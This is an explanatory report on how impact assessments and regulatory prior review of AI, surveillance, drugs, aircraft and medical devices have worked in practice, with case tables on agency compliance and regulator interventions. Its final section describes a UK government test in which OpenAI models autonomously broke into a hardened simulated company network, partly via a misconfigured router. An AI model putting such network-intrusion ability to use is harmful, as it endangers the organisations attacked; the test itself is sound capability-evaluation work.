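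There are other signs that departments have skipped some assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relays an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been published, by the Treasury Board, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to do one. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "and some are", implying that others are missing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official in each department sign a statement of compliance before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. This suggests that no one was already checking compliance. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress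 on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the improvements.

It remains unclear whether the assessments that departments did write changed anything. The officials in charge told Kaye that the assessments had improved as lawyers and subject specialists joined the computer staff who wrote the early ones. The clearest benefit Kaye describes went to outsiders. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, found an unusually detailed analysis published with the assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted people. They could use this on behalf of clients even if the immigration department had not changed the tool.

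### American agencies and the deadline of April 2026

US agencies have faced a stricter rule for AI, under which they must stop any use that fails the requirements. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, required impact assessments and other safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply but could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one called "high-impact" and gave agencies 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

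According to the National Law Review's summary, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must also monitor the system, train its users and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's work, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires the agency to report any waiver.

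FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the passing of the 365-day deadline on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read their public inventories.

| Agency | What it had done around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment |
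| Labor | Reported no non-compliant high-risk uses; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the right safeguards, while its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
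| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated inventory |

The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs are the best sign in this record that requiring an assessment can change a project, though FedScoop does not report what was wrong with the four uses. The deadline probably mattered as much as the assessments, since an agency had to finish the work or switch the system off.

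Relabelling is harder to judge. An office assistant like Copilot is arguably not used as a basis for decisions about people, so the Department of Energy may have been correcting a mistake. But the department relabelled its own system, and that removed the requirements. This is self-referral, as under the GDPR, but one step earlier in the process.

FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review was apparently not required anyway. An agency has little need for a waiver, which it must report, if it can relabel a tool as not high-impact instead.

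Agencies also do most of this review in-house. At the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, a board chaired by the director reviews impact assessments, decides whether projects may advance and considers waivers, according to the agency's compliance plan. Such a board has Kelly's standing without her independence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with less money, including some whose tools most affect poor people, may struggle to build the safeguards at all.

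Homeland Security, whose US-VISIT assessments had once served as a model, had published no update by the time of FedScoop's report, although a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by their faces.

### Two British failures

Britain has examples of data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) that were badly written and of projects that began without one. England's Test and Trace programme began in May 2020 and asked people with COVID-19 for the names and contact details of those they had met. In July, after a legal threat from the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, the government admitted that it had launched the programme without a DPIA. It said there was no evidence that anyone had used the data unlawfully. The haste was understandable in a pandemic,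 but the programme relied on people trusting it enough to name their friends, and a short assessment would have taken little time.

The Home Office wrote a data protection impact assessment for its trial of GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants released on immigration bail. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, began asking questions in 2022 after a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International. In March 2024 it found the assessment inadequate. The Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive it is to record someone's location around the clock, or shown why this was necessary and proportionate when less intrusive methods might have worked. The regulator ordered it to correct its documents and warned it about similar tracking in future, but the trial had ended about three months earlier.

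### What fifty years of environmental assessment suggest

Environmental law has a much longer record. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, on which Congress roughly modelled the privacy assessments, requires US agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking any action that significantly affects the environment. It does not require them to choose the greener option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as the decision is informed.

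At first many agencies resisted, and critics dismissed the statements as useful only to consultants and law reviews. Bamberger and Mulligan recount how this changed. A presidential order in 1970 strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, which then issued increasingly detailed guidelines. Judges read the act broadly and halted projects whose statements were inadequate. Environmental groups used the published statements in lawsuits and press campaigns. Agencies then hired specialists and began to consider the environment earlier. Agency staff credited the outside pressure for these changes.

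Privacy assessments had none of this support. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had challenged one in court, and a federal judge had refused to order the release of drafts because they preceded a decision. This comparison is better evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than the two RFID cases because it covers many agencies over decades. However, public concern about the environment was also rising in the 1970s.

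Early redesign probably changes many more projects than lawsuits and publicity do. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014, from official estimates, that fewer than 1% of environmental reviews were full impact statements and fewer than 5% were shorter assessments, while the rest fell under blanket exemptions. Karkkainen's *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) described how agencies avoid full impact statements by adding safeguards until they can declare that the project will have no significant impact. A road builder might move the route away from a wetland to avoid years of paperwork and a possible lawsuit. The environment gains if the safeguards work, but Karkkainen complained that agencies seldom went back to check.

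Nobody can say with much confidence how often environmental assessment changes decisions, because agencies alter some projects before they write anything down. Whether the effect will last is also uncertain, because in 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations and the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' assessments.

### Paperwork or quiet redesign

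In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst identifies two aims for these assessments. The first is to make firms think about harm early enough to prevent it, and the second is to create a record from which regulators and the public can learn. He expects the first aim to go badly, at least at first. Only the firm knows its system well enough to assess it, so any rule leaves the firm a lot of discretion, which it will use in its usual way. Its lawyers want to avoid liability, and a frank list of dangers would help anyone who sues. Its managers want to ship the product. The likely result is a document that meets the rule but commits the firm to very little.

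The natural reply is that assessments lead to quiet redesigns, and both US-VISIT and Karkkainen's account support it. But in both cases someone outside the project had leverage. Kelly could go to Congress, and environmental groups could go to court. There is little comparable evidence on private firms writing DPIAs that no outsider will read, and Selbst's prediction looks more plausible for them. His second aim depends much less on good will, as the Canadian immigration lawyers found. Selbst also thinks the habit of documenting their work may slowly change how engineers do it. That would fit the environmental record, though the change there took years of litigation.

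Departments that use Canada's tool are supposed to complete the assessment twice, at the start of design and again just before launch. Comparing the two versions would be an easy way to see which safeguards a team added in between and whether its risk score fell. The comparison would not prove that the assessment caused the changes, but if a department's two versions never differed, that would be a reason to doubt that its assessments change its projects. However, the instructions call for departments to publish only the second version.

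## What reviewers decide, and what a refusal changes

Outside reviewers usually approve the plans that reach them, with conditions. Outright refusals are rare in all the regimes below, and a reviewer who objects often has no power to stop the project.

### How often reviewers refuse

The largest set of decisions comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Under Article 27 of *Regulation (EC) No 45/2001* (2001), it had to check any processing likely to present specific risks to people. It had two months to give an opinion, not counting time spent waiting for information, and could take two more in a complex case. If it missed the deadline, its silence counted as approval, but this never happened up to 2010.

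Between 2004 and December 2018, when the system ended, the EDPS issued about 1,170 of these opinions. According to its *Annual Report 2010*, it usually concluded that the processing broke no rule, provided the institution followed its recommendations. The EDPS gave no exact share of these conditional approvals. By the end of 2010 it had issued 527 opinions and had never needed to enforce a recommendation with a binding decision.

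Most conditions were modest, such as a limit on how long to keep data, a clearer notice to the people concerned, or a tighter contract with a supplier. Some dealt with more serious problems. In 2010 Frontex, the EU's border agency, planned to collect names, security risks and health details of people on deportation flights. The EDPS thought existing law could serve only as a provisional basis for this, and asked for a review of whether Frontex needed a more specific law. It also told Frontex to set up procedures to protect the passengers' rights, but did not tell it to wait for a new law.

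The EDPS sometimes checked whether institutions had followed its advice. In March 2018 it gave the European Central Bank recommendations on a plan to have a contractor track what people wrote about the bank on social media. The EDPS reported that its inspectors visited in November and found that the bank had followed the recommendations and that its communication team now used almost entirely aggregated data.

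But these opinions are weak evidence about dangerous technology. About 90% of the risky operations that institutions reported in 2018 concerned administrative procedures such as recruitment, appraisals and disciplinary inquiries. The EDPS could improve how an institution appraised its staff, but could hardly forbid appraisals altogether. Many of the early checks also covered systems already in use, because the EDPS had a backlog from before it existed.

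American city councils review more contentious projects. By January 2022, twenty-two cities and counties had adopted ordinances requiring elected politicians to approve surveillance technology, including police equipment. A department typically submits an impact report and a use policy, which sets out what the department may do with the technology and the data. Every approval of a use policy therefore carries conditions, though the department usually drafts them. In Oakland, a Privacy Advisory Commission examines the proposal before the council votes, as the city's chief privacy officer explained to GovTech.

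By January 2022, politicians in the seven Californian jurisdictions with such ordinances had permanently rejected one proposal, sent several others back for more work, and never ordered a department to stop using existing equipment, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet by supporters of the ordinances. Santa Clara County's policies covered more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions had about ten policies each. That makes the rejection rate about 0.5%, although the count mixes policies with types of technology.

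The fact sheet was meant to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt an ordinance, and it presented the low rejection rate as reassurance. Its stronger claim is that most proposals were amended several times before adoption. A manager in Oakland's transport department said the required questions made staff and suppliers deal with matters they might have overlooked. This is plausible, but it comes from a hand-picked witness. The fact sheet also does not list the amendments, so readers cannot tell whether they were major restrictions or changes of wording.

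Seattle's council has approved every group of reports in the city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*, though a register of adopted reports would not show refusals. Other evidence suggests that objections carried little weight. In the South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), a local researcher said that the city's chief technology officer passed none of a community working group's recommendations on to the council, on the grounds that police policy or the impact reports already dealt with them. In October 2025 the council expanded police surveillance over the objections of civil liberties groups and the city's own Community Police Commission, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025).

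Seattle's city council had approved the police cameras as a pilot, in an ordinance that provided for a public dashboard and a decision at the end on whether to continue. The first real check came from a new mayor, Katie Wilson, who in 2026 paused part of the expansion until outside researchers had audited its effect on privacy and civil rights. She also had licence plate readers switched off until they complied with a new state law, The Urbanist reported.

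San Francisco had 53 approved use policies by August 2024, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), which does not count refusals. Departments were supposed to submit policies for their existing technology by December 2019, but more than five years after the ordinance passed, 31 of those technologies still had no approved policy, including 22 that belonged to the police. The ordinance lets departments keep using existing technology until the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, decides on a policy, so a department loses little by submitting late.

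The district attorney and the sheriff had exempted another 48 technologies by certifying that compliance would obstruct their work. In March 2024 voters also let the police try new technology for a year without a policy, and keep using it after that until the board decides. The law originally required approval before use, but for much police equipment it now works more like a duty to notify afterward.

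### Advice, warnings and bans

News reports often use "blocked" for regulatory measures with very different legal force. The written advice that follows a prior consultation does not prohibit anything, though a deployer that ignores it will struggle to present a later breach as an innocent mistake. The authority can also issue a formal warning that the planned processing is likely to break the law. This puts more pressure on the deployer but still does not forbid the project. Only a temporary or permanent ban forbids it, and a company that defies a ban risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

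Biometric systems in France used to need advance authorisation from the regulator, the CNIL, but the GDPR ended that power and left the CNIL to give advice. Nice-Premium reported that the CNIL explained this change in February 2019, after the city of Nice announced a trial of facial recognition on volunteers. The city had written to the CNIL on 1 February, which left time for only one meeting. The CNIL complained that the rush prevented a thorough analysis, but it could no longer delay the trial by withholding authorisation.

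Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Dublin. It asked questions about Facebook Dating, Google's chatbot Bard and Meta's AI training and pressed for a delay in each case, and the companies agreed to wait. The regulator had formal powers to back its requests, but the delays were voluntary, and these interventions were not prior consultations under Article 36. Informal intervention and prior consultation can be hard to separate in practice, since the regulator also invites deployers to tell it informally that a formal request is coming.

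### What happened in eight cases

The table includes one approval, for contrast, and two cases in which the regulator acted only after launch.

| Case | What the reviewer examined, and when | Main objection | Legal force | What followed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two French high schools, 2019 | A plan for facial recognition at the gates, after the region had approved it | Less intrusive means were available | Non-binding opinion | A court annulled the region's decision | Stopped |
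| SARI Real Time, Italy, 2021 | A finished police system, not yet active, with an impact assessment | No legal basis; mass surveillance | Unfavourable opinion | No known police use | Stopped, unless the law changes |
| Swedish police, 2019 | Planned forensic software, with an impact assessment | No decision on how long to keep some data | Advice | Free to start after filling the gap | Almost unchanged |
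| Facebook Dating, Ireland, 2020 | A product ten days from launch | No impact assessment supplied | Informal pressure and an inspection | Launched eight months late | Later, with some privacy changes |
| Google Bard, Ireland, 2023 | A product days from launch | No impact assessment supplied | Informal pressure | Launched one month late | Later, with better notices and controls |
| Meta's AI training, Ireland, 2024–2025 | A plan to train on public posts | Unresolved privacy concerns | Request to pause | Began eleven months late | Later, with modest safeguards |
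| Snap's My AI, UK, 2023–2024 | A chatbot already in use | Poor assessment of risks, especially to children | Provisional notice, which the regulator dropped | Stayed available throughout | Better assessed; little visible change |
| FaceBoarding, Milan Linate airport, 2025 | A system whose operator had announced the launch to the regulator | Central storage of passengers' biometric data | Ban | Stopped after more than a year of use | Stopped late |

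#### Facial recognition at French schools

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved facial recognition cameras at the entrances of one high school in Nice and one in Marseille. Cisco was to supply the equipment, and each school would temporarily store the biometric profiles of consenting students in a database on site, according to the IAPP's *French region awaits CNIL opinion on facial recognition at high schools*. The region asked the CNIL, France's data protection authority, for an opinion. In October 2019 the CNIL replied that the schools could achieve security and smooth entry by far less intrusive means, according to MLex's *Facial-recognition trial conducted in French schools breaches data protection rules, CNIL says* (2019).

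Sources disagree about how far the project had gone by then. *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition* (2020) dates the installation to February 2019, and MLex describes a year-long test. A Politico report, quoted in Statewatch's *French privacy watchdog says facial recognition trial in high schools is illegal*, mentions only plans for a trial. If the cameras were already running, the region had put the system into use without waiting for the CNIL's opinion.

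The region could legally have disregarded the opinion, according to Biometric Update's *French privacy regulator finds facial recognition gates in schools illegal*. A lawsuit by campaigners settled the matter. In February 2020 the administrative court in Marseille annulled the region's decision because only the schools had the power to make it, and because the plan broke the GDPR by relying on students' consent, according to Statewatch's *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France*. The first reason had nothing to do with privacy. The CNIL's opinion probably strengthened the campaigners' case, but nobody can say whether it would have stopped the region by itself.

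A Swedish municipality tried a similar system to record school attendance. Sweden's regulator fined the municipality about €20,000, partly because it had neither assessed the risks properly nor consulted the regulator beforehand, according to Biometric Update. The French region, which did consult its regulator, still couldn't go ahead with its project but wasn't fined.

#### Two police systems, two answers

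SARI Real Time was designed to compare the faces of people passing a set of cameras with a watch-list of up to 10,000 faces and alert officers to a match. Italy's interior ministry bought it in 2017, along with a related system called SARI Enterprise, according to IrpiMedia's *Lo scontro Viminale-Garante della privacy sul riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale*. The regulator objected to SARI Real Time in April 2021, about four years after the purchase.

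The ministry had argued in its impact assessment that the system would delete images immediately. The regulator answered that the software would have to create a biometric template of everyone in view, including people at political protests, to find one person on the watch-list. Garante Privacy's *Riconoscimento facciale*, the regulator's statement on the decision, calls this a move from targeted to universal surveillance. The regulator also found no law that authorised the processing. It said an adequate law would have to address who may go on the watch-list, what happens after a false match, and how well the system works for ethnic minorities.

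This refusal did more than delay the project, because the ministry could not fix the main defect by adding safeguards and needed parliament to act. Later in 2021, Italian lawmakers temporarily suspended facial recognition in public places, except for police uses that the regulator approves. In 2018, however, the regulator had raised no objection to another police facial recognition system, SARI Enterprise, which searches police records for a match to a single photograph.

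The Swedish case resembles SARI Enterprise more than SARI Real Time. Sweden's police wanted their forensic centre to use facial recognition software to compare images from crimes with a register of known people. Their own assessment found no particular risk to privacy, but they consulted the regulator, Datainspektionen, because the software was new. The request came under Sweden's law on police data, not the GDPR. Datainspektionen's three-page reply is *Förhandssamråd om Polismyndighetens planerade användning av programvara för ansiktsigenkänning mot signalementsregistret* (2019).

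The law allows police to process personal data only if this is "necessary", and the Swedish regulator followed an EU court ruling that the word covers whatever is needed to perform a task effectively. It accepted that the software would be much more effective than officers searching by hand. It objected only that the police had not decided how long to keep the "feature vectors", the strings of numbers that represent the faces in the crime images. It told them to decide this before they started, and closed the case without asking to see the answer. The systems reviewed in Sweden and Italy posed different risks, but the Swedish review was also less thorough. The regulator's reply does not discuss how often the software might pick out the wrong person, which the Italian regulator treated as a basic question.

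It also covered only the system that the police had submitted. A few police employees used Clearview AI without authorisation. This commercial app matches faces against photographs collected from the internet. The regulator, by then renamed IMY, learned of the use from the media and found it unlawful, according to its *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*.

In May 2026 Sweden's parliament voted to let the police use real-time facial recognition for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims and people suspected of serious crimes, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. A reviewer who refuses such a system because it lacks a legal basis, as happened in Italy, can delay it only until the legislature provides one.

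#### Facebook Dating, Bard and Meta's AI training

Facebook told the Irish regulator on 3 February 2020 that it would launch its dating service in the EU on 13 February. The regulator complained that it had received no impact assessment, and on 10 February its officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office and collected documents. Facebook postponed the launch until October. The regulator then said that Facebook had explained how it would use the data and had changed the product to address the regulator's concerns. A dating service can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the eight-month delay probably gave users some real protection, but the regulator's statement is too general to tell how much.

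Google planned to bring its Bard chatbot to the EU in June 2023, after launching it in most of the world. The Irish regulator said it had seen neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU a month late, on 13 July, with clearer information for users and more control over their data, and agreed to report back after three months. The announced changes somewhat improved how Bard handled Europeans' data, but none concerned false or dangerous answers, and there is no sign that it was safer in any other way.

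Meta's delay was the longest of the three. The company planned to start training AI models on 26 June 2024, using public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June at the Irish regulator's request. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on AI models in general. The board delivered it in December.

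Meta began training on 27 May 2025. By then it had written clearer notices, made its objection form easier to use and added measures to filter and de-identify the data. But it kept the central feature of its plan, which was to use people's posts unless they objected. noyb had wanted it to ask for consent first. The board's opinion may matter more in the long run than these changes, because it also gave other developers guidance.

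#### My AI and FaceBoarding: review after launch

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, released its chatbot My AI to paying users in February 2023 and to everyone in April. In October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which provisionally found that Snap had assessed the chatbot's risks poorly, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in Britain until it had assessed the risks adequately. Snap rewrote its assessment. The regulator was satisfied with the new version and the safeguards it described, and closed the case in May 2024.

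The threat of a ban clearly improved the assessment, but My AI remained available throughout, so the children the regulator worried about used the chatbot for a year before the case ended.

Notifying the regulator in advance does not prevent this either. According to Garante Privacy's decision, the company that runs Milan's Linate airport told the Italian regulator that it was about to introduce FaceBoarding, which lets passengers pass security and board by showing their faces. On 24 May 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted an opinion that such systems are acceptable only if passengers alone hold their biometric data or the key that unlocks it. In this case the opinion did point to a safer design, but Linate stored the data centrally and used its system until the regulator banned it in September 2025.

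The EU's own administration still receives advance advice on AI. In its June 2026 newsletter, relayed by Europrivacy, the EDPS announced recommendations for a chatbot on the EU's visa platform.

### Do large firms get gentler treatment?

Critics of data protection enforcement sometimes claim that regulators refuse public bodies but negotiate delays with large companies. The cases above seem at first to fit that pattern. The two unfavourable opinions issued before launch went to a regional council and an interior ministry, and neither project is known to have gone ahead as planned. Facebook, Google and Meta received no formal refusal, and all three launched after delays of one to eleven months. The ban at Linate did apply to a company, but the city of Milan owns a majority of it.

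But reviewers rarely refuse public bodies either. The EDPS reviewed only EU institutions and bodies, and it normally let them proceed with conditions. The Swedish police received a three-page answer with one correction. Public bodies submit most of the formal requests in this record, so counting only refusals makes review look harder on them than it is.

The law explains part of the remaining difference. A public authority generally needs a law that authorises what it does, and negotiating with a regulator cannot produce one. A company can often rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. A better objection form or a stricter data filter can change the outcome of that weighing. Meta could therefore satisfy the Irish regulator by changing its plan, an option the Italian interior ministry did not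 have.

Governments sometimes take formal measures against large companies. Italy's data protection regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. In January 2025 the same regulator blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose owners had told it that EU law did not apply to them. Outside data protection, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But both Italian bans came after launch, and OpenAI's ended in the kind of settlement that Google reached without being banned.

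The claim is therefore right about how regulators have handled the best-known products, but it does not show favouritism. The Irish cases are also unrepresentative because they became public. There may be no public record of cases where a company redesigned a product after a call from the regulator, or launched it unchanged after one.

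## Whether regulators have the staff, expertise and time to judge

The Irish regulator pressed Facebook and Google for delays partly because neither company had supplied an impact assessment. Checking whether a document is true is much harder than noticing that it is missing. The reviewer needs staff who can test the applicant's claims, access to the product, enough time, and independence from the applicant.

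Shortages of expertise, access, time and independence lead to different mistakes. Reviewers who lack expertise check what they can, such as whether the applicant filled in every section, and either take the rest on trust or refuse what they don't understand. Reviewers who lack access may study one version of a product carefully while the company sells another. Reviewers who lack time rush approvals if they have a deadline, and otherwise build up a backlog. A regulator that depends on the applicant will tend to err in the applicant's favour, however many experts it employs.

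### Data protection authorities

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024) describes conditions inside Europe's data protection authorities. The agency held 70 interviews across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, in most cases with an authority's head and the officials in charge of international cooperation and of complaints or investigations.

An overwhelming majority of data protection authorities said the GDPR had greatly increased their workload, and many said money and staff had not kept up. The law requires authorities to deal with every complaint, however minor, so complaints come first. Some authorities had no capacity left to investigate risky data processing on their own initiative.

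Authorities also had trouble recruiting experts. They compete with private employers for lawyers and IT specialists, and some countries require them to hire through civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. Several interviewees said that authorities were mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI.

Officials rarely say their budget is big enough, and the agency left workload statistics to other bodies, so the interviews don't show how large the shortage is. Budgets have also grown. Ireland's authority went from about 30 staff and a budget of less than €2 million in 2014 to about 250 staff and €28 million by 2024.

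These authorities receive too few requests for prior consultation to be overloaded by them. The shortage does more damage by making it unlikely that deployers who fail to consult will be discovered. The Dutch authority suspected that this was why deployers did not ask. The interviewees mostly blamed deployers' poor understanding of risk, especially in AI. Some also described public bodies that did not consult because of fear or distrust, much like the Polish managers.

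### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to aim to decide on priority drugs within six months and on others within twelve, later ten. If it misses a target, the drug is not automatically approved. But the fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA would have a hard time getting it renewed if it had missed its targets.

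*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether review deadlines had affected the quality of the FDA's decisions. It found that approvals of new drugs had begun to bunch in the weeks before the deadline. It then counted later problems among drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline and compared them with those among drugs approved at other times.

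| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 1% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 5% of the drugs approved just before the deadline would be. The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs can change the result substantially.

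That made errors in the data important. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the researchers had some of the data wrong, and that the difference was not statistically significant after the officials' corrections. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a longer analysis that Carpenter and three other colleagues published in 2012, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the last stage of deliberation.

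Another possible explanation is that a drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it would probably cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. The bunching is hard to dispute. Haste plausibly caused some of the later harm, but the odds ratios are too uncertain to establish how much.

### How Boeing's software escaped full review

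No aviation authority has enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the design on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

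The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when the readings for the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the force of the turn were both high.

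In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly. Boeing also stopped requiring the force reading, so a single faulty sensor could activate the system. The company did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment for this version. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

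The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a bad sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS.

There is evidence that Boeing should not have reviewed itself, but delegation alone does not explain the failure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged. However, the FAA's own officials made decisions about an earlier version of the software, and more independence would not have helped them without a rule requiring Boeing to resubmit every significant change to them.

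Ending delegation would also have required about 10,000 more employees and an extra $1.8 billion, according to the FAA acting head's 2019 Senate testimony. A more realistic remedy is for the government to review the novel and safety-critical parts itself and delegate the routine ones, and Congress moved in that direction in 2020. This works only if the agency can tell which parts are critical, but Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system.

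### Certifiers who work for the manufacturer

The EU leaves the certification of riskier medical devices to private companies called notified bodies, which manufacturers choose and pay. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, to certify its breast implants. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its file. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave the staff time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

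The case does not prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because PIP also deceived the certifier. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the rules then in force did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits or test devices. However, an inspector from the FDA, which PIP did not pay to certify anything, had found serious failings at the factory in 2000. That inspection concerned a different product, implants filled with salt water, so it only suggests that the fee mattered.

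In 2014 the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten posed as a prospective customer and approached notified bodies, which certify medical devices in the EU, with a file for a vaginal mesh that was really supermarket mandarin netting. Three of them indicated that they saw no serious obstacle to certifying it. Certifiers had an incentive to be lenient, because a manufacturer that found one too strict could try another. EU law has since tightened supervision of notified bodies and requires them to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

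### What a serious test of a frontier model takes

A reviewer cannot judge much about a frontier model from submitted documents alone. In December 2026, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the most demanding government test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The test measured whether three OpenAI models could break into a well-defended company network without human help.

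UK AISI first had to build the network, called Zero Energy. This took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find, so a model had to find its own way through.

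*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but with no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. It received no instructions beyond this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of a success |
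|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At the median price, the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000. The main expense was the five months of expert work, which proved less useful than UK AISI had hoped because two models beat the test the first time the institute used it. UK AISI can still use Zero Energy to check whether another laboratory's model has caught up, but can no longer use it to measure how much better the next model is than GPT-6.2 Astra.

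The setup also had a misconfigured router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. A real attack usually involves breaking into a network and then moving around inside it, and the mistake largely removed the first step. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test the two steps separately, starting one test outside the network and the other inside.

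The result is still strong evidence that the Astra models can work their way through a hardened network once they have a foothold. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the head start was evidently not enough by itself. But a rule that depended on whether a model can break in from outside would need another test. The network was also easier to attack than a real one because nobody was watching for intruders and UK AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. However, better tools or a larger budget might have improved the models' performance, and Thesis9 notes that the institute regards the results as a minimum.

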